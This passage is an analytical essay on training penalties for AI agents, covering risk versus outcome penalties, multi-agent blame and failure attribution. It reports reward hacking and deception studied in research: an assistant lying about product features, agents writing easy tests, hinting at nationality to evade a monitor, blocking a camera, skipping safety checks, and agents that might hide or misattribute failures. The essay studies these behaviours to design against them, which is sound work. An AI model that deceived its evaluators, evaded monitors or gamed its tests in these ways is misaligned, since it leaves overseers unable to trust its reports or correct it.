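Information about harm can guide an agent's decision only if the agent has it beforehand. Bajtelsmit and Thistle quote Kaplow and Shavell's later point that assessing harm accurately can't influence injurers who didn't know how much harm they might cause. If a migration agent can't tell valuable databases from trivial ones, penalising it by the exact loss after each failure guides it no better than penalising it by the average loss.

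#### How training could discourage checking

Suppose an assessor estimated risk only from the agent's own record of its work. If Grigorev's agent had used Terraform's preview option, its record would have contained evidence of the danger. Without the preview, the record would lack that evidence and the assessor would estimate a lower risk, so training on its estimates would favour skipping the preview. The agent could learn to stop checking even if it had no tendency to avoid bad news.

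A company can counter this by giving the assessor its own access to the system. It can also penalise a proposal more if an easy, standard check is missing than if the check was done and the result was reassuring. When an agent reports a hazard, the company should penalise it only for the risk that remains in the plan it then proposes.

### Late, hidden and misattributed failures

An outcome penalty removes the advantage of a reassuring proposal, but it gives the proposer an incentive to keep failures from being penalised. The average penalty falls when failures appear only after the training run has ended or the company has stopped monitoring the migration, when they involve damage that nobody looks for, or when the company blames them on a faulty disk. If the company penalises every failure of the slow plan but fewer than 30 per cent of the fast plan's failures, the fast plan becomes the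 better choice for the proposer.

When the penalty is for foreseeable risk, making a fast plan look like a slow one lowers it by 18 on every proposal, or 1,800 over 100 migrations. When the penalty is for outcomes, hiding a failure lowers it by 2,000, but 100 fast migrations produce only one failure on average, so the total gain is similar. An agent would probably learn to disguise risky plans sooner than it would learn to hide failures, because disguising a plan lowers the penalty in every run, whereas the agent can learn to hide failures only from the few runs that fail. But an agent that understands the penalty has a much stronger motive to hide a failure that has happened than to disguise any single plan.

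If the company waives the penalty when a disk failure caused the damage, the proposer has a reason to leave a record that fits several explanations. The company should therefore collect the logs itself, keep monitoring for as long as damage might take to appear, and not let the proposer decide what counts as success.

### An assistant that misleads its evaluator

Two experiments with language models show how an agent can learn to influence the signal used to judge it. They recommend opposite remedies.

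*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters usually judge an answer before seeing its results, so they have to predict whether it will help. The model can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues ran their main test in a simulated shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the three products only by asking an AI assistant. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, which sometimes left a feature unspecified. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and rated the assistant. The researchers compared two ways of getting these ratings.

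- In the ordinary version, the simulated customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation.
- In the hindsight version, the customer first decided what to buy and learned from a simulation whether the product met the requirement, then gave the rating.

They scored the customer's actual result from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

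With one common training method, the assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its satisfaction rating averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true score was +0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use finished assistants, across ten shopping scenarios. These assistants were based on another model, Llama-3-8B.

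| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true scores.

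#### Why the simulation helped

An evaluator who has just talked to the assistant bases predictions on beliefs the assistant has influenced. Liang and colleagues instead take the prediction from a separate simulation, which can run without access to the conversation. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't change the simulation's errors by talking more persuasively. When they replaced the large simulation model with the assistant's own smaller model, the true score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

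The experiment is strong evidence against relying on an evaluator that knows only what the agent has told it. It is weaker evidence against forecasts in general, because an assessor with access to the product table could have caught the false claims before anyone bought anything. Similarly, an assessor who can inspect the database could catch false claims about it.

The shop's outcomes were also much easier to simulate than a rare failure. One simulated purchase is enough to expose a lie about whether a television has 8K resolution. But a migration would nearly always succeed in a single simulation, so a company would have to show the evaluator the failure rate over many runs, or a simulation that reveals the hazard itself.

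### An agent that sets up its own success

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, were concerned with agents that act over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on the rewards that follow it as well as its own. An agent can therefore learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what each step is trained on:

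- Ordinary training = reward for this step + rewards for later steps
- MONA = reward for this step + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later

The overseer acts as the assessor here and must make the forecast without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can understand why each step is useful. An early step that secretly prepares a later trick gets no credit when the trick works.

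They tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. On average over ten training runs of each method, the agent trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

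An agent rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the direction of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as an agent could without that information, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

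In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could get both boxes into the hole by blocking the camera with one of them first. The reward for the second box offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, and agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

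The three settings were designed to make such tricks possible, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce lasting collusion, but it didn't, so that setting could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The monitor also mattered less than the loan result might suggest. When they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, the agent still hinted at nationality instead. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

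#### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of hindsight feedback in the loan task, replacing the overseer's forecast with a trial run. A fixed copy of a model read the agent's rewritten application and made the decision, and approval for the rewriting step depended on how that decision turned out. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this led the fixed model to make decisions that scored well. Training each step separately did not prevent this once approval depended on a result that the step could influence.

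### Do the two experiments conflict?

In reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback addresses misleading advice given in a single step, but argue that it encourages tricks spread over several steps. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to stick to forecasts and find other ways to stop an agent from deceiving the forecaster.

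One way to reconcile the papers is to see both methods as reducing the agent's influence over the signal used to judge it. In the shop, the assistant could influence the customer's forecast, so Liang and colleagues used a simulated outcome instead. In the programming task, the agent could influence the later score by writing easy tests, so Farquhar and colleagues did not use that score to train the earlier step.

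Each method removes the incentive for one kind of influence but leaves the incentive for the other. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of the incentives, an agent trained with MONA has no reason to control later rewards but still has a reason to influence the overseer's approval. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings still gains by steering what the customer does next, which is harmless only if the final rating measures what the customer needs.

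The quality of the outcome measure explains much of the difference between the results. In the shop, the outcome showed whether customers got the feature they wanted, but in the loan task it rewarded using nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the agent can distort forecasts but the company can measure results properly. MONA is most useful when the overseer can judge each step but either the agent can distort the measured result or that result is the wrong thing to reward.

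Neither team tried its method on the other's tasks. MONA probably wouldn't have helped in the shop, since Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent flattery or other tricks that need only one step. Simulated outcomes wouldn't have helped in the programming task if the simulation had used the agent's own tests, but they might well have worked with independent tests.

A migration agent can influence both signals if it writes the proposal and the checks that decide whether the migration succeeded. The company could give the assessor independent access to the database and have someone else write the checks. A trial run on a copy of the database would then be useful evidence, because persuasive wording in the proposal couldn't change its result. The agent could still learn to exploit any difference between passing the trial and migrating the database well, such as damage that the checks don't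 cover.

#### What each method gives up

Hindsight simulation cannot detect hazards that its world model leaves out. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, where consequences take a long time to develop.

An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible plan if the forecasts are ideal, and that it does at least as well as copying an expert if the forecasts are based on that expert's way of working. But they do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect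 and correct those systems' tricks.

MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training on later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's earlier objection that a model trained on one step at a time might still learn to pursue goals over many steps.

Finally, the company must choose how much the agent may do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. The command that deleted Grigorev's database was a single step, so MONA would have helped only if the overseer had recognised the danger before the command ran.

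## Who should pay when other agents approved or carried out the proposal?

Grigorev's database would have survived if the agent had previewed its delete command, if Grigorev had refused it, or if he had taken the agent's earlier advice to keep the new site in a separate project. The agent and Grigorev therefore both caused the loss.

Under an outcome penalty, when a migration fails, the company has to work out whose action caused the failure before it can charge anyone 2,000, and it has to divide the sum if several agents contributed. A risk penalty applies to the proposal itself, so the company can charge the proposer 20 for the fast plan before the approver has decided anything. But the risk also depends on how carefully the approver checks the plan, and charging the proposer doesn't affect that.

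### Giving the approver a stake

Suppose the approver can run a check that costs it 1 and stops 60 per cent of failures. For the fast plan, the check lowers the expected harm from 20 to 8. An approver that bears a share *s* of the harm saves 12*s* by checking, so it gains overall only if *s* is more than 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

If the company penalises only the proposer, the approver has no reason to check the proposal, whether the penalty depends on the outcome or on foreseeable risk. An agent that carries out the plan likewise has no reason to stop when something looks wrong.

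Whoever sets a risk penalty also has to make an assumption about whether the approver will check the plan. When the fast plan is the only one available, it is worth 10 − 8 − 1 = +1 to the company with the check and −10 without it. A charge of 20 would therefore discourage a migration that is worth doing if the approver checks it, while a charge of 8 would encourage one that loses money if the approver doesn't.

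Giving the approver too large a share of an outcome penalty weakens the proposer's incentive. Suppose the two agents split the harm equally. The approver checks fast plans but not slow ones, because its half of the saving on a slow plan is only 0.6. The proposer then averages 10 − 4 = 6 from the fast plan and 6 − 1 = 5 from the slow one, so it proposes the fast plan. The approver checks fast plans and the proposer prefers slow ones only if the approver's share is between a twelfth and a third.

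Sometimes no division of the harm gives both agents enough reason to check. Suppose only the fast plan is available and the approver's check costs 3. The proposer can also run a check, which costs 3 and halves the risk. Running both checks costs 6 and leaves an expected harm of 4, for a total of 10. The approver's check alone would give a total of 11, so the company wants both. If the proposer checks, the approver's check reduces the expected harm by 6, so the approver must bear at least half the harm for its check to be worthwhile. If the approver checks, the proposer's check reduces the expected harm by only 4, so the proposer must bear at least three quarters, and the two shares add up to 125 per cent.

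In 1982, Bengt Holmström proved a general result about this problem, which is known as moral hazard in teams. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) summarises the result. If nobody can observe each member's effort, and the members' shares must add up to exactly what the team produces, then in general no way of sharing leads everyone to make the effort that is best for the team. Each member bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit. Remedies include monitoring members' effort and setting penalties that don't have to add up to the team's loss.

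A company that trains AI agents can easily use penalties of that kind, because nobody has to receive the money. After a failure, it can subtract the whole harm, 2,000, from each agent's reward. It must also credit both agents with the plan's value, since an approver penalised for failures but not rewarded for successes would do best to refuse everything. However, each agent's reward then depends on the other's mistakes, which adds to the noise from rare failures.

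### Do language models respond to their share?

Malenfant tested this with a game in which two agents each choose one of several options. They can see the options' values, but one of each agent's options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that other agent must pay a query cost of 0.10 and give up a task of its own worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. The right choice is the most valuable safe option. An agent gets 0.15 for choosing correctly and another 0.50 if both agents do.

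The table gives one agent's payoff if agents always pass on and follow warnings, and choose wrongly without one.

| | Other agent queries | Other agent doesn't query |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent does its own task | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query. But an agent that queries alone loses heavily, so querying is the better choice only if the agent thinks the other is more than 90 per cent likely to query too.

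To isolate the effect of an agent's share, Malenfant gave each model a scripted partner that always queried, so the team succeeded exactly when the model also queried. The two agents' bonuses for team success added up to 1, and Malenfant varied the model's share, α, and the query cost, *k*. Querying therefore added α to the model's payoff and subtracted 0.35 + *k*. A model that maximised only its own payoff would query when α was greater than 0.35 + *k*, which is a share above 45 per cent when the query cost is 0.10.

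Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three of the models switched to querying close to the predicted share. The last two columns show how often the models queried when querying would lose them 0.05 and when it would gain them 0.05.

| Model | Average distance from the predicted share | Queried at a loss of 0.05 | Queried at a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% |
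| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% |

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting, so they had no switching point. All five models answered questions about the payoffs almost perfectly, so these two had not misunderstood them. Fable queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where querying reduced its own payoff, and in its written reasons it sometimes put the other agent's safety first. Opus queried in 46.3 per cent of such decisions. It rarely queried when its share was just below the predicted one, so it must have queried more often when its share was much lower. Its small average distance therefore describes only part of its behaviour.

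An approver built on GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore skip a valuable check if its share of the harm was too small. Fable may not be a safer choice, because it behaved differently when both agents acted freely. It then queried in only 55.6 per cent of cases when queries cost nothing, and never when they cost 0.40. Its teams didn't succeed at any cost level. The models' instructions also stated the payoffs, so these experiments don't show what the models would learn from penalties during training.

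### Team success without safety checks

Malenfant then used GEPA, in which a model reads records of past attempts and their scores, then rewrites its own instructions. The scores came from the game's overall payoff. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, and its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

It had learned to exploit a pattern in the original games, where the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. An agent could therefore succeed without querying by choosing the second-highest. To test this, Malenfant froze the new instructions and changed the games. In one version, the unsafe option had no relation to value, and in another it was always the least valuable. The table shows Muse's team success.

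| Instructions | Original games | Unsafe option unrelated to value | Unsafe option least valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| After GEPA | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| After CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is an easy test, because an agent can succeed there by choosing the most valuable option. The middle column is stronger evidence that the optimised instructions depended on the pattern.

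The results for Opus show that team success can be a poor guide to how an agent will perform when conditions change. Three optimisation runs produced three sets of instructions, all with 100 per cent success in the original games. With one set, Opus queried every time and kept succeeding when the games changed. With the other two, it almost never queried, and its success fell to 12.5 per cent and then 0. An approver rewarded for successful migrations could learn to approve any plan that resembles past successes, and the company might notice only when its databases changed.

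#### Crediting the difference a check makes

Malenfant proposes CREDIT, the method in the table's last row, as a remedy. GEPA still generates the candidate instructions, but CREDIT changes how the training program evaluates them.

1. It makes four versions of each game that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. No rule based on visible values can succeed in all four.
2. It plays each version with a query and again without one, then subtracts the best score without the query from the score with it.
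3. If the agent queried in all four versions, it gets credit equal to the smallest of the four differences, or no credit if that is negative.

Training first covers each skill separately (querying, passing on warnings and using warnings), then all three together. By the end, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time in all three kinds of game. OLMo-7B, a much smaller model, had a 42.2 per cent success rate in the original games, compared with 2.9 per cent under ordinary GEPA, but still often failed to use the warnings it received.

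A company would have to change the third step by averaging the differences, weighted by how common each kind of database is, rather than using the smallest one. If 1 database in 50 has hidden links, a check changes nothing on the other 49, so the smallest difference would be negative and the approver would never earn credit for checking. CREDIT can also train agents to make unnecessary checks. When the unsafe option was always the least valuable, Opus kept querying every time, although none of its queries improved the score.

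Another approach is to reward each contribution when an agent makes it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent part of a table of ratings and asked the team to find the option with the highest total. An agent earned more for a message that raised the probability its teammates should assign to the right option. Raising this from a quarter to a half for one teammate was worth one bit.

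They compared this with training that rewarded only the team's final result. On seven new tasks with a combined maximum of 700 points, the message rewards improved three small models by about 32, 25 and 28 points, and the outcome rewards improved them by about 11, 2 and 3. This supports judging each agent's conduct separately. However, the training program had access to the right answer when it scored each message, whereas an assessor doesn't know in advance whether a migration will fail.

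### Responsibility and blame

After a joint failure, a company may want to know both how much an agent's action mattered and how bad the action looked beforehand. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure for each.

An agent's degree of responsibility for a result depends on what happened. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on the agent's action. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

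An agent's degree of blame is its average responsibility over all the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner when only one of them has live bullets and nobody knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

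When a migration needs both a proposal and an approval, the proposer and approver each have responsibility 1 for a failure, because either could have prevented it. These figures add up to 2, so they are not shares of a single penalty. If three approvers vote by majority and all approve, each approver's responsibility falls to 1/2, while the proposer's is still 1.

Multiplying the proposer's degree of blame by the harm gives the risk penalty again. If the proposer thinks the fast plan will fail 1 time in 100 and expects the approver to accept it, the proposer's degree of blame is 0.01, whether or not the plan fails. Multiplying this by the harm of 2,000 gives 20, the fast plan's risk penalty.

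But the result depends on whose beliefs the company uses. Suppose a fast migration fails on a database with hidden links, which either agent could have found by checking. Fast migrations fail on half of such databases, but the proposer thought the risk was 1 in 100, and the approver, who had read a reassuring summary, thought it was 1 in 1,000.

| Agent | Responsibility | Blame, from its own beliefs | Blame, from what a check would have shown |
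|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Approver | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Judging agents by their own beliefs would reward the approver for reading only the summary, just as it rewards a proposer for not checking. Chockler and Halpern's definition works with either the beliefs agents had or the beliefs they should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. He has no blame based on what he believed, but a lawyer might argue that he should have known and checked, which would give him a high degree of blame.

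The definition also leaves out intentions and alternatives. Proposing the slow plan has a degree of blame of 0.001, even though it was the best choice available, so blame in this sense doesn't imply fault.

People's judgements about causes also depend on what they consider normal, and a later definition of causation reviewed in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) takes this into account. If an approver nearly always accepts plans without checking them, people may come to see that as normal and attribute a failure to the proposer alone. A company should therefore decide what it expects of approvers before anything goes wrong.

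### Finding the agent behind a failure

Researchers have tested whether language models can read the record of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible, a task called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with short records of about 9 steps and long ones of about 29. The table shows how often each model was right.

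| Model | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages fit test sets of only 63 short and 28 long records, so small differences between models mean little.

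Models' internal activations may contain more information about the failure than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of smaller models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of short records, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled failures.

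More complete records help too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures, including everything the agents had read as well as what they wrote. A method that only read the records found the right step 30 per cent of the time with the full records, but 17 per cent with only the agents' outputs. The best method, which could rerun the system from a suspect step, found the right step 33.3 per cent of the time and the right agent 66.7 per cent. Even the experts who labelled the failures often disagreed at first, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

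#### Two rules for naming the culprit

Part of the difficulty is deciding which step counts as responsible. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow the Who&When rule, under which the responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Their method traces how errors spread from step to step, and it beat the previous best accuracy at identifying the responsible step by 3.45 points on long records and 4.40 on short ones. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it.

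If a careful approver would have stopped a bad plan, the company would penalise the proposer under the first rule and the approver under the second. If it follows the first rule, the approver again has no reason to check.

Under the second rule, the approver is penalised for the 60 per cent of failures that its check would have stopped. It then loses 12 on average if it skips the check on a fast plan, and 1 if it checks. The proposer is penalised for the other failures, so it averages 10 − 8 = +2 from the fast plan and 6 − 0.8 = +5.2 from the slow one. Both agents therefore have the right incentives, the approver to check fast plans and the proposer to choose the slow one.

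This assumes that the investigation always correctly identifies which of the two agents was at fault. If it is right only two times in three, the approver still gains 7 by checking a fast plan, but the slow plan's advantage for the proposer shrinks from 3.2 to 0.4. If accuracy fell below about 62 per cent, the proposer would do better with the fast plan. Several of the benchmark results are close to that level, although choosing between two agents may be easier than picking one from a larger team.

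#### Dividing the harm among several agents

Both rules name a single agent, even when two agents' mistakes together caused the failure. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests a similar extension.

A company that finds several agents at fault can divide the harm among them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each agent's share is a weighted average of the harm its risky action adds to every combination of the other agents' actions. The expected harms in the migration example are as follows.

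| | Approver checks | Approver doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 8 | 20 |
| Slow plan | 0.8 | 2 |

Choosing the fast plan adds 7.2 to the harm if the approver checks and 18 if it doesn't, an average of 12.6. Skipping the check adds 12 to the fast plan's harm and 1.2 to the slow plan's, an average of 6.6. If the proposer chooses the fast plan and the approver skips the check, charging the proposer 12.6 and the approver 6.6 covers all 19.2 of the added harm. The approver would rather spend 1 on the check than pay 6.6. This division can cover the harm exactly and still encourage care because the company can see what each agent did, whereas Holmström's result concerns hidden effort. The company can also apply it before knowing how the migration turns out.

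In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used the Shapley value to explain extreme events in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. They reran the simulations with some actions replaced by safe ones that experts had specified, and found that a small group of agents usually drove each event. Four agents acting over five steps give more than a million combinations of original and replaced actions, but 1,000 random samples typically produced almost the same scores as the full calculation. To do this for a migration, a company would need a copy of the system to rerun and would have to specify what a careful proposer and a careful approver would have done.

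## How can the two penalties be combined?

A company can charge a proposer for its estimated risk and then adjust the charge once the result is known. Write *e* for the assessor's estimate of the probability of failure. As before, *H* is the harm, and *F* is 1 if the action fails and 0 if it doesn't. The mixed penalty is:

*H* × (*e* + *w* × (*F* − *e*))

The weight *w* ranges from 0, a pure risk penalty, to 1, a pure outcome penalty. If the estimate is right, the average penalty equals the expected harm at any weight, so the weight doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's choices. The weight matters when the estimate is wrong or when the agent has to learn from few results.

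Suppose the assessor puts the fast plan's risk at 0.3 per cent, when it is really 1 per cent. The expected harm is 20, but the pure risk penalty is only 6.

| Weight | Penalty after a success | Penalty after a failure | Average penalty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 205.4 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1,003 | 13 | 99 |
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 20 | 199 |

As the weight rises, the average penalty gets closer to 20, but the penalty for any one migration depends more on luck.

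### How much weight the result should get

Nobody appears to have published a rule for choosing *w* for AI proposers. The rule below is derived from ordinary statistics and has not been tested experimentally. It assumes that the agent learns from *n* comparable proposals, so the aim is to bring their average penalty close to the true expected harm. Let *b* be the assessor's error in expected harm, here 20 − 6 = 14, and let *v* be the variance of the outcome penalty, here 2,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 39,600.

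1. The assessor's error makes the average penalty wrong by (1 − *w*) × *b*.
2. Luck gives the average penalty a variance of *w*² × *v*/*n*.
3. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true expected harm, is therefore (1 − *w*)²*b*² + *w*²*v*/*n*.
4. This is smallest when *w* = *n*/(*n* + *v*/*b*²).

For the fast plan, *v*/*b*² is about 202. The best weight is therefore about 0.005 for a single proposal, 0.5 for about 200 proposals and 0.83 for 1,000. If only one migration has been observed and it failed, the penalty should rise from 6 to about 16, not to 2,000.

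The difficulty is in estimating *b*. If the company knew that the charge for this plan was 14 too low, it would add 14. Instead, it has to use the typical size of the assessor's errors on other kinds of proposal, and that figure may be wrong too. However, a rough estimate is good enough. With 200 proposals, the best weight gives a typical error of about 10, compared with 14 under either penalty alone. If the company's estimate of *b* is half or twice the true size, the typical error is still below 12.

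#### Accuracy and incentives

The most accurate penalty doesn't always give the agent enough reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the last check on an accepted slow plan lowers the agent's payoff before penalties by 0.5 and the expected harm from 2 to 1. Under the mixed penalty, checking reduces the agent's expected penalty by only *w* × 1, so it checks only if *w* is above 0.5. A company that relies on precautions its assessor can't see may therefore want a higher weight than accuracy alone would justify.

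Other considerations favour a lower weight. If penalties can't exceed 400, for example, the company can't use a weight much above 0.2. A lower weight also helps an agent that learns by trial. When both estimates are correct and *w* is 0.5, a successful fast migration scores 10 − 10 = 0 and a successful slow one scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the agent learns to prefer the slow migration even from batches with no failures. This holds for any weight below about 0.78. Under a pure outcome penalty, the agent learns from those batches to prefer the fast migration, which caused the trouble with GRPO.

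### What a driver's record is worth

Insurers have the same problem when they set a driver's premium. The average for similar drivers is stable but ignores individual differences, while a driver's own record reflects those differences but also a great deal of luck. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains the usual solution, which is to give the driver's own record a weight of *Z* and the group average the rest:

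*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*)

*n* is the number of years on record. *K* is the typical year-to-year variance of one driver's losses, divided by the variance between different drivers' true averages. The formula is the same as the one for *w*, with the group average in place of the assessor's estimate. Actuaries call *Z* the credibility of the record, and they call this way of adjusting premiums experience rating. They have to estimate *K* too, and sometimes choose it by judgement. A small *K* makes premiums respond quickly to claims, and a large one keeps them stable.

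Real records deserve little weight. Bailey and Simon, in *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience of a Single Private Passenger Car*, used Canadian data from 1957 and 1958. In the largest class of drivers, those who had just had an accident averaged 1.044 accidents in the previous year, twelve times the class average. But relative to premiums, their later claims were only 48 per cent above average, which implies a weight of 0.043 for one year's record. The data for drivers who had gone at least a year without an accident imply almost the same weight, 0.046.

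A record of three claim-free years had a weight of 0.080 in the data, but the formula would give about 0.126 if one year has a weight of 0.046. Bailey and Simon think part of this gap may arise because a driver's risk changes over time. An agent's risk can change suddenly when the company updates the model or gives it a new tool, so old results should probably count for less than the formula suggests. Records also had less weight, relative to how often claims occurred, in narrowly defined classes, whose members were more alike. By the same reasoning, the better an assessor already distinguishes safe plans from dangerous ones, the less weight the results should get.

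Personal records can still be useful when many are taken together. In *Two Studies in Automobile Insurance Ratemaking*, Bailey and Simon (1960) found that rating drivers by their accident records separated good risks from bad ones almost as well as the insurers' classes did. Both studies are about predicting claims, so they don't show whether the prospect of a higher premium made anyone drive more carefully.

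### Penalising the assessor

Another way to combine the two is to penalise the proposer only for the estimated risk, and use the pooled results to correct or penalise the assessor. Suppose the assessor has rated 1,000 fast plans at 0.3 per cent each, which predicts three failures, but about ten occur. If the company gave the observed failure rate a weight of 0.83, it would raise its estimate for the next fast plan to about 0.88 per cent. The proposer's penalty for that plan would rise from 6 to about 18, and it would then prefer the slow plan. Under a mixed penalty with the same weight on outcomes, each of the ten agents whose plans failed would have received a penalty of more than 1,600.

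The delay is harmful, since 1,000 fast migrations leave the company 10,000 worse off on average. The scheme also gives the proposer very little reason to take precautions that the assessor can't see. Suppose 100 agents share a pool, and one of them skips the slow plan's checks, which adds 18 to the expected harm. Even if the company later recovers that sum by raising everyone's charges, the careless agent's own charges rise by only 0.18. Under a mixed penalty with a weight of just 0.1, they would rise by 1.8.

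The company has to penalise the assessor for errors in both directions, because an assessor that loses reward only when a plan it called safe goes wrong will do best to call every plan dangerous. The company could, for instance, penalise the squared gap between the number of failures the assessor predicted and the number that occurred. An honest assessor would predict ten failures in a pool of 1,000 fast plans, and in about 87 per cent of such pools it would do better than an assessor that predicted three. If the company scored each migration separately, the honest assessor would do better in only 1 per cent of cases.

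But an assessor that can see the pool's failures so far could manipulate the total. Suppose it predicted five failures in the first 500 migrations and there were nine. To make the totals match, it would do best to predict nine for the remaining 500 instead of an honest five. This would raise the charge for each remaining plan from 20 to 36 because of other agents' bad luck. The company can avoid this by giving each estimate its own Brier score and then adding up the scores. The honest assessor then has the same 87 per cent chance of beating the one that says 0.3 per cent, and a past failure gives it no reason to change its next estimate.

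The assessor can still lower its total penalty by exaggerating risks to deter proposers, because even an honest estimate incurs a small Brier penalty on average, while a plan that never runs incurs none. A small credit for each completed run would offset this, but too large a credit would encourage the assessor to understate risks. Running some of the refused plans on copies of the database would help more, because the assessor could then no longer avoid having its estimates tested by exaggerating the risk.

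### Near misses

All of these schemes learn slowly because failures are rare. Near misses are more common. Grigorev had one earlier on the night he lost his database, when Terraform began duplicating everything, which showed that it was working from the wrong list.

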